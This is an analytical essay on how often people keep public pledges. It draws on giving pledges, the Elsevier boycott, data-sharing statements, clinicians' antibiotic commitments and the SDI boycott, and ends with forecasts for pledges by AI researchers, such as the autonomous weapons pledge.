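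For a while, Giving What We Can thought that drop-out hardly mattered. Its *2020–2022 impact evaluation* estimated that each pledge brought highly effective charities $22,000 they would not otherwise have received. As Whitfield later explained, the evaluation had found that average giving per pledger stayed the same or rose over time, because larger gifts from those who kept giving made up for those who stopped.

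Average giving can hide drop-out. Suppose 100 people each give $5,000 in their first year. Five years later, 50 of them give $10,000 and the other 50 give nothing. The average is still $5,000, although half of the signers have stopped. This may not matter to the charities, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether a particular signer will keep the pledge. And when the pledge is to refrain from something, signers who keep it can't do extra to make up for those who break it.

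The 2023–2024 evaluation reversed the earlier finding by measuring separately how many people gave and how much each gave. Whitfield excluded people who pledged between 2009 and 2012, who had tended to increase their donations over the years, because later signers behaved differently. People who pledged between 2020 and 2023 and kept recording donations gave about the same amount each year, so their giving didn't offset the loss from those who dropped out. The estimated value of a pledge fell by about 35% after inflation, to $15,000. Whitfield emphasizes that the drop came mostly from better data and methods and doesn't show that pledgers had become less reliable.

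Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that pledgers drop out faster than the previous estimate implied, so the shares in the table above are probably too high, at least for the first few years. It also found that those who stay give more over time, as the 2020–2022 evaluation had suggested. The two effects seem to have roughly offset each other, since the estimated value of a pledge stayed at about $15,000.

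Giving What We Can's cost-effectiveness is a poor guide to whether people keep their pledges. The organization estimated that each dollar it spent in 2020–2022 raised $30 for highly effective charities, compared with $7 in 2025. When a reader asked about this decline, Whitfield (2026), in *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)*, attributed it mainly to costs growing faster than the number of new pledges.

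### Starting with a trial pledge

Giving What We Can also offers a trial pledge, which lasts for a limited time and can be for less than 10% of income. About one in ten trial pledges leads to a lifetime pledge. The 2025 evaluation found that people who take this route keep their pledges much longer than the average lifetime pledger. As a result, the organization raised its estimate of the value of a trial pledge from $2,000 to $5,000.

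A trial could help people keep a later promise by giving them practice. They learn what it is like to live on less money, set up regular payments and perhaps start to see themselves as people who give. This would be a slow version of the foot-in-the-door effect, where the first step is months of donations instead of putting a small sign in the window.

But selection alone could produce the same result. Suppose that half of 100 interested people would give for decades and the other half would soon stop. If all of them sign the lifetime pledge, 50% will keep it. If they all start with a trial instead, and 40 of the less committed 50 decide that giving isn't for them, only 60 will go on to the lifetime pledge. Of those, 50 will keep it, so retention rises to 83% even though the trial hasn't changed how long anyone gives.

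Whitfield had anticipated the finding a year earlier and suggested that people who had already donated regularly could make a more informed choice. The members who resigned within two months in 2015 might have learned the same thing from a trial, without breaking a lifetime promise.

To find out whether trials themselves affect later giving, the organization could randomly offer some people a trial and others the lifetime pledge. It would then have to compare how much everyone in the two groups gave over the following years, including people who never signed anything. Comparing only those who end up with a lifetime pledge would bring back the selection problem.

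Whichever explanation is right, a lifetime pledge is better evidence of what someone will do if they had already spent a year doing the promised thing before they pledged.

### How much of the giving would have happened anyway

Whitfield has no comparison group to measure the pledge's effect, and relies instead on a "counterfactuality coefficient", the share of pledgers' donations to highly effective charities that would not have happened without Giving What We Can. The best guess is 33%.

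The largest source for this number is a survey answered by 261 pledgers, 244 of whom estimated roughly what fraction of their pledge donations to highly effective charities they would still have made if they had never come across the organization. Whitfield converted each answer into a number. If someone had given $10,000 and said they would have given roughly half as much, the organization took credit for $5,000. If they said close to nothing, it took credit for 95%.

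Respondents credited the organization with 55% of their giving, weighted by donation size. Whitfield assumed that it had influenced nonrespondents half as much, which lowered the figure to 40%. A second survey gave 38% by a similar method, and older evidence gave 26%. A weighted average of the three estimates was 37%. A separate survey of the largest donors gave only 14%, and including them lowered the final figure to 33%.

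The assumption about people who didn't answer is partly guesswork. Whitfield says there was no strong reason to choose one half. Assuming one quarter instead lowers the first survey's result from 40% to 33%.

A bigger problem is that respondents are guessing how they would have acted without the pledge, sometimes ten years after making it. Those who are grateful for the pledge may give it too much credit, while others may like to think they would have been generous anyway. Whitfield recognizes that people's wish to give a socially desirable answer could affect the surveys, but no one can check the answers against what would really have happened.

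The question also covers the influence of Giving What We Can's other work, which includes recommending charities, running a donation platform and bringing donors together. About 15% of the pledgers who said the organization had influenced their giving did not list the pledge as one of the reasons. A person could also have learned about effective charities from the organization and given to them every year without pledging.

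The coefficient also doesn't show how much people's total giving increased. Suppose a woman would have given 10% of her income to a local animal shelter anyway, and now gives it to a malaria net charity instead. She could truthfully answer that she would have given nothing to highly effective charities without the organization. The organization would then take credit for 95% of her donations, although the total she gives hasn't changed.

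Another reason for caution is that the estimate has changed between evaluations. The 2014 review compared the percentage that members had pledged with the percentage they said they would have given otherwise, and concluded that 51% of their donations would not have happened without the organization. The estimate fell to 26% with the 2020–2022 evidence and rose to 33% in the next evaluation. Whitfield attributes the latest rise mostly to changes in the analysis and to chance, because a few large donors disproportionately affected the earlier, smaller surveys.

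Comparing members with other people in the effective altruism movement gives a much larger number. Over 2015 and 2016, 69% of members gave at least 10% of their income on average, compared with 17.6% of non-members, a raw gap of 51 percentage points. As with virginity pledges, a lot of this gap must come from selection. The surveys also show a cluster of non-members who give 10%, so some people follow the same rule without pledging.

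Wildeford's data allow a rough comparison of giving before and after the pledge. Only about 14% of the people who pledged in 2018 had given 10% or more in 2017, while about half of those who had pledged before 2017 gave that much that year. If the two groups were otherwise alike, this would suggest that people give much more after signing than before, and that members weren't simply people who had always given 10%.

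That still doesn't show that the pledge caused the increase. Many people probably sign when they get their first real job, or soon after deciding to give more. Either would raise their donations without a pledge. The right comparison is with people who made the same decision in the same year but didn't sign, and the surveys don't identify them.

In the voting experiment in Colorado, only about 6 in every 100 pledgers who voted did so because of the pledge. Donors guessed that the giving pledge caused a far larger share of donations, about a third. A lifetime pledge with a community around it might well do more than a card signed on the way to class, but the voting estimate comes from a randomized experiment rather than from guesses. The giving pledge probably does increase donations, but the 33% is weak evidence of how much.

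### What predicts who keeps giving

Wildeford found that income was the strongest predictor of keeping the pledge. People earning more than $100,000 were far more likely to give 10% than those earning less than $30,000, even though the pledge asks for the same share from everyone. A tenth of a small income may have to come out of rent or food. People who had chosen a well-paid career in order to donate were also more likely to keep the pledge, but this is partly circular, since they had already organized their working lives around giving.

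A person who earns $200,000 and has to give up $20,000 is more likely to do it than someone who has to give up $2,500. This doesn't fit a simple theory of temptation, which would predict that people break a pledge when keeping it costs them the most money. How much the signer has left afterward seems to be what matters. This finding may not apply to a pledge that would require someone to give up the high income itself.

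Members who missed the 10% target still gave more than comparable non-members. Among non-students who gave less than 10% of their income, members gave 4.5% on average and non-members gave 2.4%. Selection could explain this difference too, but counting pledges only as kept or broken would miss it. Someone who pledges 10% and gives 5% every year for thirty years has broken the pledge, but may still have done far more good than someone who pledged nothing.

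In the survey, people who had pledged longer ago were somewhat more likely to be giving 10%, but the donation records show fewer people giving as the years pass. The results probably differ because people who stop giving also stop answering surveys, so the longest-standing members who still respond are unusually loyal. For the same reason, a survey of a profession's remaining members would make old pledges look better kept than they were.

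### The Giving Pledge and the Anthropic founders

The best-known giving pledge among the very rich is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Billionaires who sign it publicly promise to give at least half their wealth to charity, while they are alive or in their wills.

Fifteen years after the Giving Pledge began, few signers had fulfilled it, according to a study by the Institute for Policy Studies that Fortune (2025) described. Among the original 2010 signers who were still alive, only one couple had done so. Most signers had become far richer since they joined. The institute is critical of large fortunes, and the study's director, Chuck Collins, gave away his own inheritance, but the institute has invited the public to examine its data and methods.

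A signer who plans to leave everything to charity can keep the promise without giving away a dollar before dying, so the low count doesn't mean that the others have broken their word. For most of a signer's life, nobody can tell whether that person will keep the pledge. It therefore has no retention curve like that of Giving What We Can, where a missed year is visible soon afterward.

A pledge is also harder to fulfill during the signer's lifetime if their fortune keeps growing. Suppose a woman with $2 billion signs and gives away $1 billion over 15 years, but investment growth leaves her with $6 billion. She has given away half of what she had when she signed, but only a seventh of the $7 billion she has given or still has. Whether she is on track depends on whether she pledged a share of her wealth at signing or a share that includes later growth.

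It is also unclear when the money counts as given. The institute found that most of the signers' charitable donations had gone to private foundations and donor-advised funds rather than directly to operating charities. A donor-advised fund is an account for charitable money. The donor gives up ownership immediately but can recommend later which charities receive it. A signer can therefore fulfill the pledge by moving money into such an account, long before anyone benefits from it. Whitfield had a smaller version of this problem and excluded gifts to these funds when estimating the share of pledgers' donations that reached effective charities.

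In a newer pledge from the AI industry, Anthropic's seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80% of their equity in the company, as Fortune reported in October 2026, when the company filed to go public. It is too early to judge whether they will. Keeping the promise would cost them a great deal of money, but the share structure would let them keep voting control. As with the Giving Pledge, outsiders will learn more from yearly figures on how much of the stock has reached working charities than from the size of the promise.

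## Pledges by scientists and clinicians about their own work

Scientists and clinicians have also made public promises about how they will do their jobs, such as where they will publish, whose money they will accept and when they will prescribe a drug. Keeping these promises can harm a career, which donating a tenth of a salary rarely does, because it can mean giving up a grant or a place in a good journal that colleagues who made no promise can still take.

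### The boycott of Elsevier

In 2012, after a blog post by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, academics began signing an online pledge called the Cost of Knowledge. They accused Elsevier, a large publisher of scientific journals, of charging too much and restricting the exchange of information. Signers could promise not to publish in its journals, not to referee for them and not to do editorial work for them. Nearly 16,000 people signed over the next four years, and more than 80% of them promised not to publish in the journals.

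Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016), in *On the Cost of Knowledge*, checked whether signers had kept that promise. They searched Google Scholar, ResearchGate, LinkedIn, personal websites and similar sources for what the roughly 500 signers in chemistry and 500 in psychology had published since signing. The website's creator gave them the dates of most signatures, and most Elsevier papers show when the journal received them, so they could usually tell whether a paper was submitted before or after the signature.

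They couldn't identify 21% of the signers, and another 19% had apparently published nothing since signing. Of all signers, 37% had published only with other publishers and 23% had published with Elsevier. So 38% of the identified signers who had published (23 ÷ 60) had broken the promise within four years. In the full sample, 29% of the chemists had broken it, compared with 17% of the psychologists.

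The 38% figure is unfair to some signers, because scientists often don't choose where their papers go. The first or last author usually decides. Signers were middle authors on 65% of their Elsevier papers in chemistry and 46% in psychology. If those shares apply to signers as well as to papers, about 10% of the chemists and 9% of the psychologists published with Elsevier as the sole, first or last author. Almost all of the difference between the two fields would then come from middle authors, who had little say in the choice of journal. They could still have kept the promise by taking their names off the papers, but they would have lost credit for their work.

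In other ways the figure is too lenient. It leaves out papers that Elsevier's journals rejected or were still reviewing. When a paper had no submission date, Heyman and colleagues gave the signer the benefit of the doubt, even if they thought the signer had fairly obviously broken the promise. The figure also covers only four years, a small part of a career.

The study covered only publishing, so nobody knows how the different kinds of promise compare. Outsiders can check editorial work because journals list their editors, but refereeing is usually anonymous, so a signer who kept refereeing for Elsevier would probably never be found out.

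The study also had no comparison group, but a rough calculation can partly substitute for one. Suppose Elsevier publishes one in six papers in a field, and a scientist who doesn't care about publishers writes five papers in four years. The chance that none of them appears with Elsevier is $(5/6)^5$, or about 40%. With ten papers it is about 16%. Among signers who had published, 62% had avoided Elsevier, so they probably avoided it more than indifferent colleagues would have. But people who were angry enough to sign may have been avoiding Elsevier already. A better study would compare signers' papers before and after signing with those of similar colleagues who never signed.

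Heyman and colleagues describe the Elsevier boycott as a social dilemma. A signer does best if she keeps publishing with Elsevier while everyone else stops, because she gets the prestigious publications and the publisher still has to reform. Pledges to give money or abstain from sex have this problem less, if at all. A lone boycotter achieves almost nothing, but a donor's $8,000 buys the same number of malaria nets whether or not other people keep their pledges.

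### Data that authors promise to share

Many scientific papers contain a much smaller promise in their data availability statement, which explains how other researchers can get the data behind the results. Authors often write that they will send the data to anyone who makes a reasonable request, and other researchers can test this promise by sending a single email.

Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, tested on a large scale whether researchers who say they are willing to share their data do so. They checked every article published in January 2019 by 333 open-access journals that required a data availability statement. In 1,792 of these articles, the authors had written that they were willing to share their data. When the team asked for it, 254 authors (14%) replied. *Breaking the silence of sharing data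 in medical research* cites the published count of 123 authors (7%) who provided the data in a usable form.

Not replying is harder to excuse here than in the records of giving pledges, because the authors had mostly promised to answer. But some of them may never have seen the email, and Gabelica and colleagues also asked for consent to take part in a study, which could have discouraged replies.

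Acciai, Schneider and Nielsen (2023), in *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours*, dealt with both problems. Posing as students about to start a PhD, they emailed researchers who had published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* or Nature group journals and had clearly stated that their data were available on request. Software recorded whether each email was opened. About 72% of the researchers opened the email, and of those, only one in five shared any data or offered to.

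Archer, Barks and colleagues (2025) asked for even less in *Data sharing statements*. They emailed clinical-study authors to ask whether they were able and willing to share their data, and when, but did not ask them to send any.

| Study | Authors asked | Replied (%) | Shared or agreed to share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabelica and colleagues | 1,792 | 14 | 7 (shared) |
| Acciai and colleagues | 1,634 | 54 | 14 (shared or willing) |
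| Archer and colleagues | 419 | 33 | 10 (able and willing) |

(The summary of the 2025 paper gives the last figure as 31%, but that is the share of the 137 people who replied.)

*Evaluation of Data Sharing* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) looked at 487 clinical trials in three leading medical journals. Authors declared that they would share data from 334 of the trials, but only two data sets were publicly available on a journal's website. Authors can declare data sharing without promising to post the data there, so the 0.6% figure in circulation isn't a follow-through rate.

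Gabelica and colleagues concluded that authors who promise data on request are no more likely to provide them than authors who promise nothing. A newer paper, *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses*, is consistent with this. It describes requests for data or results sent to researchers who had run brain-imaging studies, apparently whether or not they had promised to share anything. About 52% of the requests got a reply and 29% produced something useful, which is better than any of the rates in the table. The comparison is loose, since some of the requests were for information rather than full data sets, and the people asking sometimes knew the researchers they wrote to. Still, these results give little sign that the promises helped.

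The most likely reason is that many of these authors never decided to promise anything. The journal required a data availability statement before publication, and "available on reasonable request" was the easiest one to write. Requests then come from strangers after the paper is out, when the student who organized the files may have left. The stranger's name can also affect the response. Acciai and colleagues found that, among authors who opened an email from a student at an American university, those who saw a Chinese name were 7 percentage points less likely to reply than those who saw an Anglo-Saxon one.

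### Signed letters in the examination room

The most encouraging evidence on professional pledges comes from medicine. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and bronchitis, although most know that antibiotics don't work against viruses and that overuse breeds resistant bacteria. They do so partly because they believe patients expect it.

Meeker, Knight and colleagues (2014), in *Nudging Guideline-Concordant Antibiotic Prescribing*, ran a randomized trial at five community clinics in Los Angeles. Of the 15 clinicians they approached, 14 agreed to take part. Seven each signed a poster-sized letter to their patients, which included the clinician's photograph, and displayed it in their examination rooms for 12 weeks. In the letter, they explained what antibiotics can and can't do and promised to avoid prescribing them when they were likely to do more harm than good. The other seven displayed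 no letter. The researchers used records of 954 patients' visits to measure how often each group prescribed antibiotics for infections that don't call for them.

| | Before (%) | During the 12 weeks (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with a posted letter | 43.5 | 33.7 | −9.8 |
| Clinicians without one | 42.8 | 52.7 | +9.9 |

The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, 19.7 percentage points, which is larger than any randomized estimate for a signed card or an honesty oath. The clinicians don't seem to have achieved it by recording colds as more serious illnesses, because the share of diagnoses that justified antibiotics didn't change significantly.

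But half of the estimated effect comes from a rise in inappropriate prescribing during the cold and flu season among the clinicians who had no letter. The estimate assumes that the other group's inappropriate prescribing would have risen just as much without the letters. Randomization is meant to justify that assumption, but with seven clinicians in each group, one or two with unusual habits could make a large difference. Only 235 of the visits took place while the letters were up. The confidence interval for the effect runs from about 6 to 33 percentage points.

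The letter also addressed the patients. A patient who has just read that antibiotics won't cure a virus may not ask for any, which makes the doctor's promise easy to keep. Meeker and colleagues accept this possibility and point out that the letters would be just as useful if they worked this way. The possibility matters more for what we can learn from the trial about promises, since most people who see a scientist's pledge can't make it easier to keep.

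Measurement stopped when the 12 weeks ended, so the trial can't show whether the clinicians went back to their old habits after the letters came down.

### Larger trials of clinicians' commitments

Sallis, Bondaronek and colleagues (2020) tested the idea with far more doctors in *Prescriber Commitment Posters to Increase Prudent Antibiotic Prescribing in English General Practice*. In a six-month trial, they randomly assigned 196 practices or groups of practices to commitment posters, posters plus a recorded message on the telephone booking line, or neither.

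The posters alone had no clear effect on antibiotic dispensing. Practices that received them dispensed an estimated 5.7 more antibiotic items per 1,000 patients than the control practices, with a margin of error from 9.8 fewer to 21.1 more. The starting level was 463 items per 1,000 patients.

The English trial would have detected an effect like the one in Los Angeles unless the share of antibiotics prescribed unnecessarily is less than half the estimate used here. The English data covered all antibiotics, including necessary ones, which would dilute any change. In Los Angeles, the letters reduced inappropriate prescribing by 37% relative to what the control group's trend would predict. In England, according to estimates cited by Sallis and colleagues, as many as 23% of antibiotics may be unnecessary prescriptions for respiratory infections. Cutting those by 37% would lower the total by 8.5%,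 or about 39 items per 1,000 patients. Practices confirmed that posters were up for only about 56% of their doctors, which reduces the expected drop to about 22 items. The trial ruled out a drop of more than 10.

The English doctors may not have made much of a commitment. In Los Angeles, a researcher visited the clinics, took the photographs and got each clinician's consent in person. In England, the researchers asked for a photograph and a handwritten name, then mailed out the finished posters. They didn't ask for signatures because they worried about misuse, and they can't be sure that every doctor read the poster, since an office manager could have handled everything. English appointments are also shorter, at about 10 minutes rather than 20, which leaves less time to explain to patients why they aren't getting a prescription.

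The recorded message did seem to help. It told callers that the practice's doctors don't prescribe antibiotics for infections that usually get better on their own, and suggested seeing a pharmacist. In a secondary analysis, adding the message reduced antibiotic dispensing by about 18 items per 1,000 patients, or 4%. This fits the suspicion that the Los Angeles letters worked partly by influencing patients.

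Two American trials tested pledges that covered more than antibiotics. In the earlier one, 45 clinicians at six clinics were invited to commit to avoiding unnecessary scans for back pain and headaches and unnecessary antibiotics for sinus infections. Those who agreed got a reminder of their commitment when they saw a relevant patient, along with weekly emails and leaflets to hand out. The intervention made no difference overall. Unnecessary orders for back pain fell by 1.2 percentage points, but clinicians also ordered more of the possible substitutes, so some may have technically kept their promise by ordering something else instead. Three months after the reminders stopped, the small improvement for back pain had gone.

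*Using Behavioral Economics to Reduce Low-Value Care Among Older Adults* (2024) reports a more successful trial, with 81 clinicians and 8,030 patients. Clinicians committed in writing to avoid three kinds of care that tend to do older people more harm than good, such as sleeping pills for insomnia. Clinics started the program at different, randomly chosen times. Patients received one of these kinds of care in 20.5% of the months before the program started and 16.0% of the months after. None of the three fell significantly when analyzed separately. The program also included posters with the clinicians' photographs, weekly emails suggesting alternatives, and leaflets mailed to patients before their visits, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the commitment.

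These trials suggest that a commitment can help clinicians when they also get reminders and their patients are informed, but the effect is probably a few percentage points rather than 20.

### The physicists' pledge against missile-defense money

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a system to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles. The resulting research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), became known as Star Wars. Its managers courted university scientists, and about three thousand of them asked about funding. In 1985 physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois responded with a boycott. The signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", as quoted by the American Physical Society.

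By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, including majorities in 59 physics departments by the organizers' count, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The signers included Steven Weinberg and several other Nobel laureates. A British version had reached departments with 1,051 scientists by that November, and 545 of them had signed, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*.

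Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of these people later took the money. A count would be useful because hardly any other pledge by scientists is so well suited to study: it has thousands of named signers, one clearly defined act and forty years of later behavior. Someone with the list of signatures and the program's old grant records might still be able to do the count.

Physics Today reported that SDI and the Pentagon were funding a growing share of physics research as the number of signatures grew. The money could have gone to people who hadn't signed, so this doesn't show that signers broke their word. But it suggests that a boycott can have little effect on the program it targets even when most signers follow through.

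Keeping the promise would have been much harder for some signers than for others. *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* quotes a physics professor, a colleague of the signers at the time, who said that the military was where the money was and that other research funds were getting tight. But a theorist who needed only a blackboard and a salary gave up nothing. Physicists at government and industrial laboratories had little control over who paid for their work, so for some of them the pledge would have amounted to a promise to resign. Their organizers instead circulated a letter to Congress that asked for limits on the program and did not commit its signers to anything.

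Signing may also have made the promise harder to break. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate that he wasn't interested in funding outspoken opponents of the department's aims, even for basic research. If his staff acted on that, a signer who changed her mind might have been refused the money anyway. Her unbroken pledge would then be weak evidence of willpower.

Many signers, though, wanted mainly to persuade Congress and the public. APS's *Interface with the Public* observes that anyone who only wanted to refuse the money could have done so silently. The signatures could still persuade people even if some signers later took the money.

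### Specificity, visibility, cost and reminders

The cases differ in how clearly the pledge defined the promised behavior, who could see if the signer broke it, what the signer gave up by keeping it, and whether anything kept reminding the signer of it.

| Promise | How specific was it? | Who could see a breach? | What did keeping it cost? | Was there a reminder in view? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
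| Not to publish with Elsevier | Very, though co-authors often chose the journal | Anyone who looked up the signer's papers | Places in prestigious journals | No | 38% of signers who published broke it within four years |
| To share data on request | Loosely; authors could judge what was reasonable | The person who asked | Time, and perhaps an advantage over rivals | Only in the published paper | 7% to 14% shared or agreed to |
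| To avoid unneeded antibiotics (Los Angeles) | Loosely; it depended on clinical judgment | The patient, who might not recognize it | An awkward conversation | Yes, in the examination room | 20-point fall in inappropriate prescribing |
| To avoid unneeded antibiotics (England) | Loosely, as in Los Angeles | The patient, as in Los Angeles | The same conversation in less time | Yes, for at least half the doctors | No effect |
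| To refuse missile-defense funds | Very | Colleagues and the funding agency | Research money, for those who needed it | No | Apparently never measured |

The last column gives the effect of pledging for the antibiotic trials but the rate of follow-through for the Elsevier and data-sharing pledges, so it doesn't show that doctors keep their pledges more often than chemists do.

How specific a pledge is doesn't explain the results very well. The most specific promise did best in the experiment with 21 oaths, but the Los Angeles letters, which left almost everything to the clinician's judgment, had the largest measured effect in this section. Vague wording probably did weaken the data-sharing pledges, because an author who didn't want to reply could tell himself that the request wasn't reasonable.

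How likely anyone is to look for a breach seems to matter more than whether anyone could see one. Every paper in an Elsevier journal is public and carries its authors' names, but checking a thousand signers took so much work that Heyman and colleagues stopped at two fields. When a scientist refuses to share data, the person who asked always knows, but that person is often a student with no influence over the scientist's career. Professional pledges often have a huge potential audience but nobody checking them, whereas the audiences in household and laboratory studies were mostly nearby and paying attention.

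Of the factors considered here, the difficulty of keeping a promise has the most obvious reason to matter, but the evidence for it is the least clear. Sending a file is usually much easier than giving up a prestigious journal, yet far more authors failed to send a file than boycotters broke their pledge. Difficulty may still matter, because the boycotters had chosen to make their promise, while many of the authors had only filled in a required section of a form. Some doctors in the English trial may also have had a poster put up on their behalf. A promise arranged by someone else is probably a poor test of how people treat their own.

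The case for reminders is somewhat better. The commitments that worked were the ones clinicians saw again when making a decision, and in the one trial that kept measuring after the reminders stopped, the benefit disappeared. Where the commitment is displayed also matters. In France, doctors hung a similar charter in their waiting rooms, where patients didn't always read it. Few of the doctors felt publicly committed by it, and some may have forgotten it was there, according to *French general practitioners’ and patients’ acceptability of a public commitment charter*. But a reminder isn't enough by itself, since the English posters hung in the consulting rooms and dispensing stayed the same.

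Reminders are also easiest to arrange for decisions made every day in the same room. A chemist chooses a journal only a few times a year, often over email with six co-authors, and a physicist might be offered missile-defense money only once in her life.

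## What the evidence predicts for AI researchers' pledges

AI researchers have signed many public documents about the risks of their field. In most of them, the signers ask a government or an employer to do something. Only a few contain a promise about the signer's own work, and a follow-through rate applies only to those.

### What AI researchers have signed

The field's best-known self-binding pledge is the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018). Its signers promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. They also call on governments to pass laws against such weapons. By the launch in July 2018, 2,400 individuals had signed, including Elon Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis (Future of Life Institute, 2018). Google DeepMind also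 signed as an organization. The pledge now has 5,218 signatures.

In 2024, scientists who use AI to design proteins signed commitments about their own research. More than 170 heads of research teams have joined, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*. Some commitments are specific. Signers agree to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for biosecurity risks, and to report research that worries them. Others are very general, such as a promise to "refrain from research that is likely to cause overall harm" (UW Medicine, *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*).

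The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" has attracted far more attention. In it, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

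Signers of other letters have also asked someone else to act. In 2023, signers of one letter asked laboratories to pause for six months. In February 2026, more than 200 people at Google and OpenAI asked their employers to limit military uses of AI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Two months later, hundreds of Google's AI researchers asked the company's chief executive to refuse classified military work, as Bloomberg reported in *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

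Recent self-binding pledges by AI researchers are much harder to find. *The AI Pledge for Humanity* has more than 1,000 signers, but it commits them to sharing their financial gains from AI and doesn't cover their research. Six companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), but a company's commitment doesn't bind its researchers personally.

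The closest thing is a May 2026 proposal, *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race*. Researchers would promise to stop work on making AI more capable for a set number of months, but only if enough of their peers at the leading laboratories made the same promise. The idea came partly from biologists who agreed to halt the research they had pioneered on "mirror life".

### The 2018 pledge and Google's Pentagon contract

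The weapons pledge went largely untested at Google until April 2026, when news broke that the company had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alexander Turner (2026), a research scientist, describes campaigning against the deal for months and then resigning over it. The contract states that the AI should not be used for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but it gives Google no right to veto lawful military decisions. Turner considers the restriction toothless.

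Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg, and Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, had all signed the pledge, and they stayed when Google signed the contract. Turner argues that anyone who keeps building AI for a military that wants autonomous weapons is supporting their development. A signer could reply that a general-purpose model isn't a weapon, and that nobody at Google knows what the Pentagon does with it. The pledge's wording allows either reading. Turner was a participant with a grievance, and he acknowledges that readers can't verify his account of private conversations.

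Dean's case shows how hard it would be to score the pledge. In March he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon over similar restrictions. In August he announced that he was leaving to start a company. In an update to the essay, Turner wrote that Dean had honored the pledge, though no public information connected the departure to the contract. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Dean said he was leaving to have more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries outside a public company, and that Google will invest in the new firm and supply its computing.

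One observer could record that Dean kept the pledge, and another that he broke it for three months. Neither could tell whether the pledge affected him, since he might have left on the same day even if he had never signed it.

### How signers are likely to behave

The safest prediction is that most AI researchers who sign a pledge will already be inclined to do what they promise. Teenagers who later took virginity pledges were already far more religious than other teenagers. Of the people in Colorado who pledged to vote and then voted, about 94% would have voted anyway. Most people who signed the weapons pledge have probably never received or wanted an offer to build a weapon.

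The signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" give some idea of who would sign a stricter promise. In a rough count reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned about safety, so it probably attracts people who already worry about AI risk.

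If a pledge calls for regular action, signers who lapse will probably do so early. In the giving-pledge records, about 41% of signers recorded no donations in the first year, and most of those who dropped out later did so within three years. A pledge to refuse something can't be broken until there is an occasion to refuse, which took almost eight years to arise for the signers at Google.

Researchers who break their pledges will also do so without announcing it. By its 2014 review, Giving What We Can knew of only 22 formal resignations, although many more members had stopped recording donations. Turner complains that signers at Google neither explained how staying there was consistent with the pledge nor announced that they no longer held to it.

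Some signers will forget or deny their promise, as many virginity pledgers did, but people whose names are online are more likely to reinterpret it. Turner quotes an interview in which Hassabis was asked about DeepMind's old agreement that Google would not use its technology for military purposes. Hassabis replied that the world had become more dangerous and that "nothing's changed about our principles", which he said had always been to make sure that benefits substantially outweighed harms. But until February 2025, Google's principles had also listed weapons among the things it would not build. Those were a company's principles, but a signer could reinterpret a personal pledge in the same way, turning a flat refusal into a promise to weigh benefits against harms.

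Researchers should keep pledges about specific, visible acts more often than pledges about general principles, though the evidence for this is weaker. The most specific of the 21 honesty oaths did best, but it did not clearly beat the plain one. The protein-design commitments offer an unusually good test because the same people made both kinds of promise at the same time. However, a laboratory's invoices show where it bought its DNA, while almost any project could pass as unlikely to cause "overall harm", so counting proven breaches could make the vague promise look better kept. A fair test would need independent judges to review the signers' research.

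A pledge will probably be hardest to keep when a researcher joins a new employer or has a large financial stake. In the low-ball experiments, an earlier agreement no longer increased compliance once the cost rose by half or more. A researcher who changes jobs may also have colleagues who have never heard of her pledge and stock that loses its value to her if she leaves. Turner avoided organizing a large group of senior employees because he thought Google could break it up by offering a few of them retention bonuses of, say, $15 million.

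Some researchers have more than money at stake. According to the walk-out proposal, foreign researchers on certain U.S. work visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs.

### A forecast for 1,000 signers

Suppose 1,000 researchers at leading AI companies sign a pledge to publish a statement each year describing the systems they worked on, and to stop working on any model whose developer skips an independent safety review. The five-year forecast below is an illustration, and two of its five assumptions are guesses.

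| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Signers who publish the yearly statement | 59% in the first year, 29% after five years | Giving-pledge curve, unchanged |
| Signers who would publish one without the pledge | 1% | Guess |
| Signers whose employer skips a review within five years | 30% | Guess |
| Of those, the share who stop work | 40% | Elsevier boycott, lowered because the cost is higher |
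| Of those, the share who would have stopped without the pledge | 36% | Pledge effect of 4 points, as in the Colorado voting experiment and Rosenbaum's matched comparison |

On these assumptions, about 590 people publish a statement in the first year and 290 do so after five years. Only 10 would have published one anyway, so the pledge effect after five years is 280 people, or 28 percentage points. This is nearly as large as the 29% follow-through rate because hardly anyone publishes a statement without being asked. The 29% could be too low, since writing a statement is much easier than giving away a tenth of one's income. But scientists rarely sent the data they had promised to share, so people don't necessarily keep a promise just because it is easy to keep.

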